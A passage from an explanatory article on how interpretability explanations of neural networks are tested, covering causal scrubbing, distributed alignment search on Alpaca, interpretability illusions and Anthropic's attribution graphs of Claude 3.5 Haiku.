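Redwood also tested the standard account of induction heads, the heads that continue a repeated phrase. A companion article, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, describes the experiments on a language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. In the standard account, an induction head gets its queries and values directly from the tokens and its keys from a previous-token head. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with those from another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the scores measure how much of this difference of 0.053 each hypothesis restores:

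| What the induction heads can use | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Only the inputs in the standard account | 35% |
| Also what the other first-layer heads pass on through their average attention to the current or previous token | 62% |
| The last three tokens for queries and keys | 76% |
| Also the unrestricted output of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 91% |
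| As in the 76% version, but treating those three heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

The queries were the weakest part of the standard account. Restricting only the queries recovered 51 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for the keys and 90 per cent for the values. One reason is that the heads seem to match several tokens in a row rather than one.

Elhage and colleagues had found the matching and copying steps in the weights of similar small models. Redwood's result is consistent with this, since a model can contain those steps and still depend on other information. But the result shows that a correct description of the main route can leave out most of what the model's performance depends on.

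Variengien, who co-wrote the study of how GPT-2 small names the right person, later applied causal scrubbing to that circuit as well, leaving the MLP layers on its paths intact. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the method at Redwood Research, described the results for that circuit as mediocre.

### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

A vague hypothesis permits few replacements. The vaguest one for the bracket network is that its final output represents whether the string is balanced. This permits swapping outputs only between two balanced strings or two unbalanced ones, so it recovers 100 per cent but explains nothing about the mechanism. Testing hypothesis F mixes activations from up to 51 strings in a single run. Its 72 per cent is arguably more impressive than the 93 per cent for hypothesis B, but there is no agreed way to weigh detail against score.

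The same problem arises when two procedures give identical results. Suppose a network compares two positive numbers by computing 1/x and 1/y and checking which is smaller. The hypothesis that one part of it computes "x is greater than y" passes perfectly, because comparing the reciprocals sorts the inputs into the same two groups as comparing x and y directly. The test can distinguish the two procedures only if the hypothesis specifies the intermediate steps. Scrubbing also can't separate two facts that always occur together in the dataset, and it only slightly penalises a hypothesis that conflates two facts that usually do.

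More seriously, a hypothesis can be wrong about which inputs matter and still get a perfect score. Imagine a network that should add up four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but whose answer is always 2 too high. Someone proposes that the network ignores the last number. Scrubbing then replaces that number at random:

| True last number | Replacement | Error of the scrubbed network |
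|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 per cent. Increases and decreases in error can cancel more easily when the network already performs badly, because the replacements can then improve some answers. Checking individual inputs would reveal the cancellation here, since the error changes in half of the cases.

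The bracket network provides a real example of an undeserved improvement in score. Hypothesis D takes the input to head 2.1 at each position from a single string. When the researchers split this input into several parts and took each from a different string, the score rose from 77 to 84 per cent, even though the new hypothesis was more specific. Some strings that pass the depth test at a position still carry a faint signal that something is wrong. Mixing several strings diluted this signal and made the network look better understood than it was, so the researchers rejected the higher score.

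Their proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose among the replacements that a hypothesis permits. In this case, the adversary would require all parts of the input to come from the same string, which the hypothesis also allows, and the score would return to 77 per cent. They did not solve the general problem, in which the adversary might divide the network into parts that don't fit the original hypothesis.

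Another option is to compare the scrubbed network's output with the original output on each input, so that gains and losses can't offset each other. Shlegeris objected that this would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random interference inside the network, which may have nothing to do with why the network performs well. A critic replied that an apparently harmless process may matter on other inputs, so anyone who wants to predict how the network generalises should know about it. Shlegeris's objection is reasonable if the goal is to explain average performance, but an explanation meant to describe the mechanism should not get credit for errors that happen to cancel.

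### Whether the test is too strict

One early reader of Redwood's article welcomed the method but worried that it "sets the bar too high" for what counts as a circuit. In the test for head 2.1, for example, one misleading replacement is enough to make the head signal an unbalanced string, because it detects a failure at any position. If each replacement had an independent 3 per cent chance of being misleading, a string with 40 positions would trigger a false alarm 70 per cent of the time. A description that is 97 per cent accurate at each position would then look badly wrong.

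A related limitation that Redwood Research lists is that the algorithm permits a swap only if two inputs agree exactly on the relevant fact. For example, an activation that represents 0.50 can't be swapped for one that represents 0.51, although an approximate explanation would predict almost no change. The researchers tried a version that assigns different probabilities to different swaps, but it raised conceptual problems that they had not resolved.

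A few months after publication, a co-author wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95 per cent would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but with much lower scores it was unclear whether the explanations were good enough to be useful or "so wrong as to be basically useless". The co-author suggested using the scores to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

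Shlegeris later argued, more critically, that explanations look bad under causal scrubbing because they really are unimpressive. Shlegeris thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples, and that the work's main contribution was to show this. Redwood gave up interpretability research within months because of the results. Shlegeris's conclusion goes further than the experiments, which covered few models and behaviours and can't show that better explanations are impossible. But the strictness of the test doesn't fully explain the low score of the standard account of induction, which rose from 35 to 86 per cent once the researchers added information that the account had left out.

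### Use since 2022

Shlegeris said there had been little follow-up work because the method is awkward to implement, it makes researchers' explanations look bad, and the field isn't very focused on checking whether explanations are faithful. The method can also be slow, because the number of paths through a network can grow exponentially as the hypothesis gets more detailed. Another researcher replied that the method had been useful on small models. In that researcher's tests, a published explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) held up quite well. Others used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles.

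Resampling activations is more widely used than the full causal scrubbing algorithm. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), which studies ablation in an image-processing network, causal scrubbing made resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation. But resampling the components outside a circuit is only part of causal scrubbing, and it doesn't test what the components inside the circuit represent.

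## Matching a language model to a price-checking algorithm

Causal scrubbing swaps activations that should be interchangeable and checks whether performance stays about the same. A related test swaps activations that should differ and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This test comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. In this theory, an algorithm explains a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the activations that supposedly represent that variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to the language model Alpaca-7B and concluded that the model checks prices with an algorithm that a person might have written.

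### Swapping one variable

The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes if a price lies between two bounds and no otherwise. One algorithm for this uses two variables, L and R. L is true if the price is above the lower bound, and R is true if the price is below the upper bound. The algorithm answers yes if both are true.

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one prompt, the base, but gives one variable the value it has on another prompt, the source:

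| Prompt | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: is $9.50 between $1.30 and $8.55? | true | false | no |
| Source: is $2.00 between $4.00 and $8.00? | false | true | no |
| Base, with R taken from the source | true | true | yes |

The experimenter then does the same in the network, copying the activations that supposedly represent R from the source run into the base run. If the explanation is right, Alpaca should now say yes, even though it says no to both prompts. Copying the source run's final answer would still give a no, so the test can distinguish an intermediate variable from the output.

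Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If they agree on 860 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 0.86. Asiaee's confidence intervals apply to this score, as they do to any average over random tests.

### Learning where the variables are

A variable may not have neurons of its own. If a network represents R as the sum of two neurons' activations, copying one neuron transfers only part of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), an earlier method by some of the same researchers, therefore looks for variables in rotated coordinates:

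1. Multiply the activation vectors from both runs by a matrix that rotates them.
2. Copy some of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network continue.

Gradient descent adjusts the matrix to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. Alpaca's vectors have 4,096 entries, so the matrix has 16.8 million. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to use for each variable. In successful searches, this was 5 to 10 per cent of them.

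The search is optimised for the predicted behaviour, like the edits that Wang and Veitch studied, so its success alone doesn't show that the network normally uses what the search found.

### Four candidate algorithms

Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. As a baseline, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one.

| Algorithm | What the swapped variables represent | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
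|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | Both comparisons, as two variables | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mid-point distance | The point halfway between the bounds | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of bounds | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

Alpaca gets 85 per cent of the prompts right. The algorithms never make mistakes, so this is roughly the highest IIA they can reach, although a swap occasionally corrects one of Alpaca's errors. The first two algorithms therefore score about as high as they could. They are compatible, because the first leaves open how Alpaca handles the upper bound. Each score is the best result across seven layers, many token positions and three training runs, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

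Wu and colleagues also checked whether the learned rotations still worked when the prompts changed:

- They trained a rotation on prompts with the bounds $5.49 and $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the first pair and 0.95 on the second.
- They put irrelevant text in front of the instruction. The IIA was 0.83.
- They asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. The IIA was again 0.83.

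As a control, they ran the search on a randomly initialised copy of LLaMA-7B, the model Alpaca is based on. Its IIA ranged from 0 to 0.69, depending on the token, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.66. They could also find a representation that made this network favour the words "dog" and "give". But the network's IIA fell to 0 on all the transfer tests, so these tests distinguished Alpaca from an untrained network.

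Together, these findings are good evidence for a content claim, namely that some of Alpaca's activations represent the results of the two comparisons. They don't explain how Alpaca works out that 9.50 is more than 8.55, which would require tracing the steps before these activations. The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker than the evidence for the first two because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, their method could miss a variable that the network represents so non-linearly that no rotation would isolate it.

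### Switching on a dormant pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how a swap can produce the predicted output through a route that the network does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. It computes three activations from an input x, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so the number reaches the output only through h₃.

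Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two activation vectors differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference that lies along the mixed direction is (2, 2, 0). We add that to the base activations:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
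| Base, with h₃ copied | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, patched along the mixed direction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches give 5, but in the last row h₃ keeps its old value. The output changes there because h₂ is set to 2, a value it never has on a normal input. The mixed direction works because it combines h₁, which differs between the inputs but does not affect the output, with h₂, which affects the output but has the same value on both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant, and they call the patch's apparent success an interpretability illusion.

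The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the right person. They used DAS to look for the position signal in the neurons of an MLP layer that is not part of the 2022 circuit. This layer turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations cannot affect anything downstream. They removed the part of the learned direction in these dimensions and patched again. For comparison, they repeated the procedure in the residual stream, keeping only the part of the direction that can affect the name movers' queries. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

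| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that the later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that has no effect by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly shifted the output toward the correct name. The residual stream result passed the same check. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream generally safer because everything the earlier layers contribute at that position must pass through it. They also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect than the original.

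The same phenomenon may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers that apparently didn't store them. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit has roughly the same effect as a change along one direction of the neuron activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit lost almost all its effect. An edit can therefore work by creating a new route through a layer that had no role in recalling the fact.

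### Whether this is an illusion

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), by the team behind the Alpaca experiment, argues that the test for illusions can reject a correct explanation. In the copying network, the output weights are (0, 2, 1). The component of the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), along these weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector produces only 20 per cent of the intended change, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5. So h₃ would count as an illusion, although it is the only route the network uses.

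That figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length makes the output 5 again. But the mixed direction then passes too, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. Neither version of the test singles out h₃. The problem is less severe in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs instead of one and removing the disconnected part doesn't always leave the same direction.

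Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from real models. The patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They noted that the preference measure can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the smaller effect still matters, since several components usually contribute to the same signal and three such effects together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also objected that each direction in the experiment on facts was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only return the source prompt's answer and would probably not work for other facts.

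The two teams agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, they also found the position signal in the residual stream, with an IIA of about 70 per cent, and hardly any of it in the MLP layer. The teams disagree about whether a pathway that normal inputs never activate is part of how the network works. Wu and colleagues regard such pathways as "simply facts about how networks work", and say the copying network can be seen as computing x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues accept that the roles in this toy network depend on the choice of coordinates and that a dormant pathway can be described as two signals that cancel, like P and Q in the first section. But they think it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a pair.

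Which side is right depends on the claim. A dormant pathway is relevant to someone who wants to control the model, but it can't be how the model reaches its answers on normal inputs. The 2023 experiments left open how often DAS finds such pathways in practice.

### Activations that the model never produces

Like mean ablation and added noise, swapping part of a vector can create activations that no normal input would produce. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such departures from normal activations with several common methods, including Boundless DAS on the price task.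 They call a departure harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. They also trained the rotation with an added penalty that keeps swapped activations closer to normal ones. On the price task, a small penalty reduced the departures without lowering the IIA. The result for Alpaca therefore doesn't seem to depend on the more extreme departures, although they warn that smaller ones can still activate hidden pathways.

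Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how readily DAS uses hidden pathways by planting some in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which swaps depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When the pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on this task relied mainly on a planted pathway. On subject-verb agreement, the share ranged from under 10 per cent in GPT-2 small to 47–76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

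These percentages show that a high IIA is compatible with the wrong mechanism. They don't estimate how often the problem occurs naturally, because Liu and Chen designed the pathways to have a large effect. Measuring how unusual the swapped activations were did not expose the problem either. On the pronoun task, swaps that worked through a planted pathway tended to look more normal than genuine successes.

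Liu and Chen had more success with a test of neurons further downstream. It keeps these neurons within the range they have in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In GPT-2 small, penalising unusual activity in later layers while training DAS also cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 per cent. The overall success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent.

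They then applied the downstream test to unmodified models. With standard methods, at most 0.8 per cent of successful swaps depended heavily on abnormal activity in later neurons, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that the problem is uncommon in practice. The exception came when the researchers barred DAS from using the directions that carry the most obvious signal in Qwen2.5-7B. On subject-verb agreement, 49 of the 154 successful swaps showed signs of a hidden pathway. But the test caught at most 2.6 per cent of the planted cases in which only the combination of neurons was abnormal, compared with 80 to 94 per cent of those in which individual neurons left their normal range.

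### Maps without restrictions

DAS can only rotate activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without further restrictions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The theorem has five assumptions:

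1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output results from some activation.
4. The network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and calculate any variable from it. If every output has some activation that produces it, the map can turn the result of a swap into an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network need not compute any of the algorithm's intermediate steps.

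The fifth assumption excludes untrained networks, but Sutter and colleagues often managed to match these too, using a small reversible neural network as the map. On the task of judging whether two pairs of items have the same relation (equal or unequal), the map reached an IIA above 80 per cent in an untrained network. They also matched Pythia language models to an algorithm that uses the order of names to name the right person. The match was perfect in untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, although the two smallest don't learn the task even when fully trained.

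| Map, tested on the 410-million-parameter model | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer non-linear map | Nearly perfect from the start |
| One- or two-layer non-linear map | Becomes perfect as training advances |
| Linear map | Rises roughly in line with the model's own performance |

Powerful maps do not always succeed. One algorithm for the equality task had an IIA of about 50 per cent with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited size of their non-linear map. IIA on the name task's test prompts was low when they used different names from the training prompts. The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. Transfer tests like those on Alpaca are therefore more important than the IIA.

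### Which maps to allow

The rotation used for Alpaca is much more restricted than the maps in the theorem, so the result doesn't make that experiment meaningless. But the restriction is an assumption about how networks represent information. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because linear maps may miss some variables, while more powerful maps may create them. They find it intuitive to favour linear maps, whose scores follow the model's own performance, but say they can't justify this formally. They recommend choosing between them case by case.

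*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do. This makes linear maps a reasonable starting point for language models. But researchers who mostly search with linear maps are unlikely to find variables that are represented non-linearly, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that there are none.

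Linear maps can also be too permissive. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some combine causally unrelated features into one that imitates the variable in the hypothesis. In one experiment, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk was greater with maps that add a linear step to the rotation, but rotations alone failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires a stricter form of causal abstraction, which assigns each one a separate part of the network.

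## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Distributed alignment search can only test an algorithm that somebody has already proposed. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that works without a prior proposal. For a single prompt, it produces a graph of the intermediate steps that lead to the model's next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The graphs describe a substitute trained to imitate part of the model, so how well they explain the model depends on whether the substitute works the same way.

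### Replacing the MLP layers

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates an MLP layer using many more units, called features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature tracks one concept.

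Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one. At layer 3, for example:

imitated output = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here a₁ lists the activations of the features in layer 1, and D₁₃ contains the weights by which those features write to layer 3. Training minimises the squared difference between the imitated and real MLP outputs at every layer, plus a penalty for active features.

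The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and its average reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. Most of the quantitative tests used a small 18-layer research model instead. Its largest transcoder had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and an error of 11.5 per cent.

The replacement model substitutes the transcoder for all the MLP layers and keeps the original attention layers. Each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from earlier layers, so errors can build up. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out easy predictions by using only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, a replacement that gives a different answer this often is a poor basis for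 explaining the original model's answers.

### Exact agreement by construction

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output at each layer and token, and add it back as a constant. In the graph, these constants appear as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs. They also freeze the attention patterns and the denominators used to rescale activations at their values from the original run.

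The local replacement model then reproduces all the original's activations and logits on that prompt. This is no evidence that the two work alike, because it would be true of any transcoder. Suppose that one number in an MLP layer's output is 10, and that a change elsewhere in the model would lower it to 6:

| | On the original prompt | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 10 | 6 |
| Good transcoder, plus a fixed error of 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 5.5 + 1 = 6.5 |
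| Bad transcoder, plus a fixed error of 14 | −4 + 14 = 10 | −3 + 14 = 11 |

Both transcoders agree perfectly with the model until something changes. Only the perturbation exposes the bad one.

With attention and rescaling frozen, the only non-linear step left is each feature's activation threshold. A feature's input is therefore a sum, and each term is an edge in the graph. If feature A has an activation of 4 and connects to feature B with a weight of 0.5, the edge contributes 2. If B's other edges contribute 3 and −1, its total input is 4. These numbers are exact, unlike the estimates from attribution patching, but only for the local replacement model.

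The connection weights combine the transcoder's weights with the output-value matrices of the attention heads in between. An attribution graph is thus partly a weight-level explanation, but many of the weights belong to the transcoder rather than to Haiku.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20 per cent. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers label the features, group similar ones by hand and present a simplified diagram.

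### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph supports the explanation that the model works out that the state is Texas and then recalls the capital, rather than answering "Austin" because it associates Dallas with Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

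The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats this experiment as the best available standard for testing an explanation, because it could have refuted the graph. If the Texas features had played no role in producing the answer, replacing them would not have changed it.

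The result is good evidence that some direction in the model's activations carries the identity of the state, and that later steps use it to choose a capital. It's weaker evidence for the whole mechanism, because it starts from the intermediate step and doesn't test how the model gets from Dallas to Texas. It also doesn't rule out a direct association between Dallas and Austin that works alongside the two-step route.

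Ameisen and colleagues give another example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which interventions confirmed the outline of a graph but not all of its details. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact, as expected from the graph. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, which would make sense if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should make the model add 6 to 6 for the last digit and answer 92, but it answered 91.

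The researchers could also check their labels for addition features, because they could record each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Several labels based on ordinary text examples turned out to be wrong. One feature seemed to represent sums ending in 5, but it responded to sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Similar mistakes would be harder to notice with a "Texas" feature, because nobody can list every context in which it might be active.

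### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph comes from unexplained errors. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way from the prompt to the output. Suppose the output gets 20 per cent of its input from errors and the rest from feature A, A gets 20 per cent from errors and the rest from B, and B gets 20 per cent from errors and the rest from the prompt. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

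For one sample prompt on the research model, the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The cross-layer graph does better on replacement, the stricter score, partly because its paths are shorter and so pass through fewer error nodes. Both scores describe the graph itself, so neither shows that the original model uses the same steps.

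Perturbations test that more directly:

| Comparison with the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating it, over 20 prompts | 0.72 |
| Cosine similarity between the effects of a perturbation in the two models, one layer later | about 0.8 |
| Normalised squared error of the predicted effect, one layer later | about 0.4 |
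| The same comparisons, many layers later | much worse |

A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the perturbation pushes both models' activations in the same direction. At 0.8, the squared error can't be lower than 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, however well the substitute predicts the size of the effect. The error of about 0.4 one layer later therefore comes mostly from predicting the wrong direction. In later layers, the predicted size can be badly wrong as well. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had nearly twice the reconstruction error of the research model's transcoder, so the results for Haiku may be worse than these.

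The case studies look more successful than these measurements, partly because of how the researchers ran them. They usually perturbed whole groups of features, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. To change the model's answer, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activations, or activate inactive features far more strongly than usual. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc. They think they need such strong interventions because their features capture the real mechanisms incompletely.

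Some of the confirmed predictions could hardly have failed. The researchers also kept attention frozen during their interventions, so a feature's direct effect on another feature follows almost automatically from the weights used to draw the edge. If the graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C and C promoting a word, then suppressing A will lower B "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it. The real test is whether C and the word also respond, and the substitute predicts those later effects less accurately.

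### Steps that the graphs leave out

Frozen attention patterns show where information moved but not why. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promotes the new one. It doesn't show that an induction head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, a step that Elhage and colleagues explained in small models in 2021.

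The problem is worse when the answer depends mostly on attention. When asked to choose the year World War II ended, the model picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to features that respond to the text after "(B)" and to the letter itself. It does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In further experiments, the researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but could only guess how attention uses them.

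Error nodes can also hide the mechanism a graph is meant to explain. When the model refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Error nodes at least show the reader where something is missing. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, without marking the omission, though a feature's inactivity is sometimes the important fact. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them.

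Letting features write to several layers can also remove real steps. For an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1. Merging makes the graph easier to read, but the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph misdescribes it.

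### A transcoder that memorises its data

The examples so far show transcoders leaving things out. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that they can also add a mechanism that the model doesn't have. Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting, but the example is simple enough to check by hand.

The model to be imitated takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It can do this with two units per number:

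|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns essentially this solution. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The model treats this input like any other, but the transcoder learned a feature that detects it and produces the whole output at once.

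The reason is the penalty for active features. The ordinary solution needs three active features for the repeated input, and the memorising feature does the job alone. As a simplified version, suppose it computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result in all three places, while the ordinary features stay inactive:

| First three inputs | Model's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
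| 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

On the repeated input, the transcoder's output is exactly right, so an error node would show no error. Yet an attribution graph would show every output depending on all three inputs, when each depends on only one. In Olah's experiments, such features became more common as the input was repeated more often and as the penalty for active features increased. Training text for language models contains many repeated passages, so this failure could realistically occur in those models, but the note does not measure how often it does.

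Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At the repeated input, the two tables for the simplified example are:

| | Model: x₁, x₂, x₃ | Transcoder: x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Change in output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Change in output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the training objective for differences between the Jacobians of the model and the transcoder. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would take too much compute, so the method compares how the two respond to small input changes in random directions. In the toy example, this removed the memorising feature, although the features that replaced it were still slightly wrong.

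Olah doesn't present this as a complete solution. A transcoder can satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons, its Jacobian will also reflect whatever else those neurons help represent, which a readable explanation should probably leave out.

### A partly known mechanism in GPT-2 small

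Researchers can partly check an attribution graph of a real model if they already know something about how the model does the task. Earlier work had found neurons in GPT-2 small that help it complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. These neurons raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of years before it. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and built an attribution graph for this sentence.

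The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted nearly the same years when the researchers changed the starting year. Given 1790, it could still promote 62, an earlier year. The feature had looked right at first because it was most active before the later dates in a series and promoted years above 12. Another feature was active only for starting years from 06 to 14, and promoted completions from 10 to about 30.

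Goodfire sees the results as support for the method, which found relevant features with little manual work. It also sees a hint that transcoders may divide up a computation differently from the model. This matters when reading a graph of a single prompt, because a feature that promotes large numbers in general and one that compares two years have the same effect when the starting year is 1711. The published features were hand-picked for being clear or interesting, so they don't show how common such mismatches are.

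### Circuits made of plain neurons

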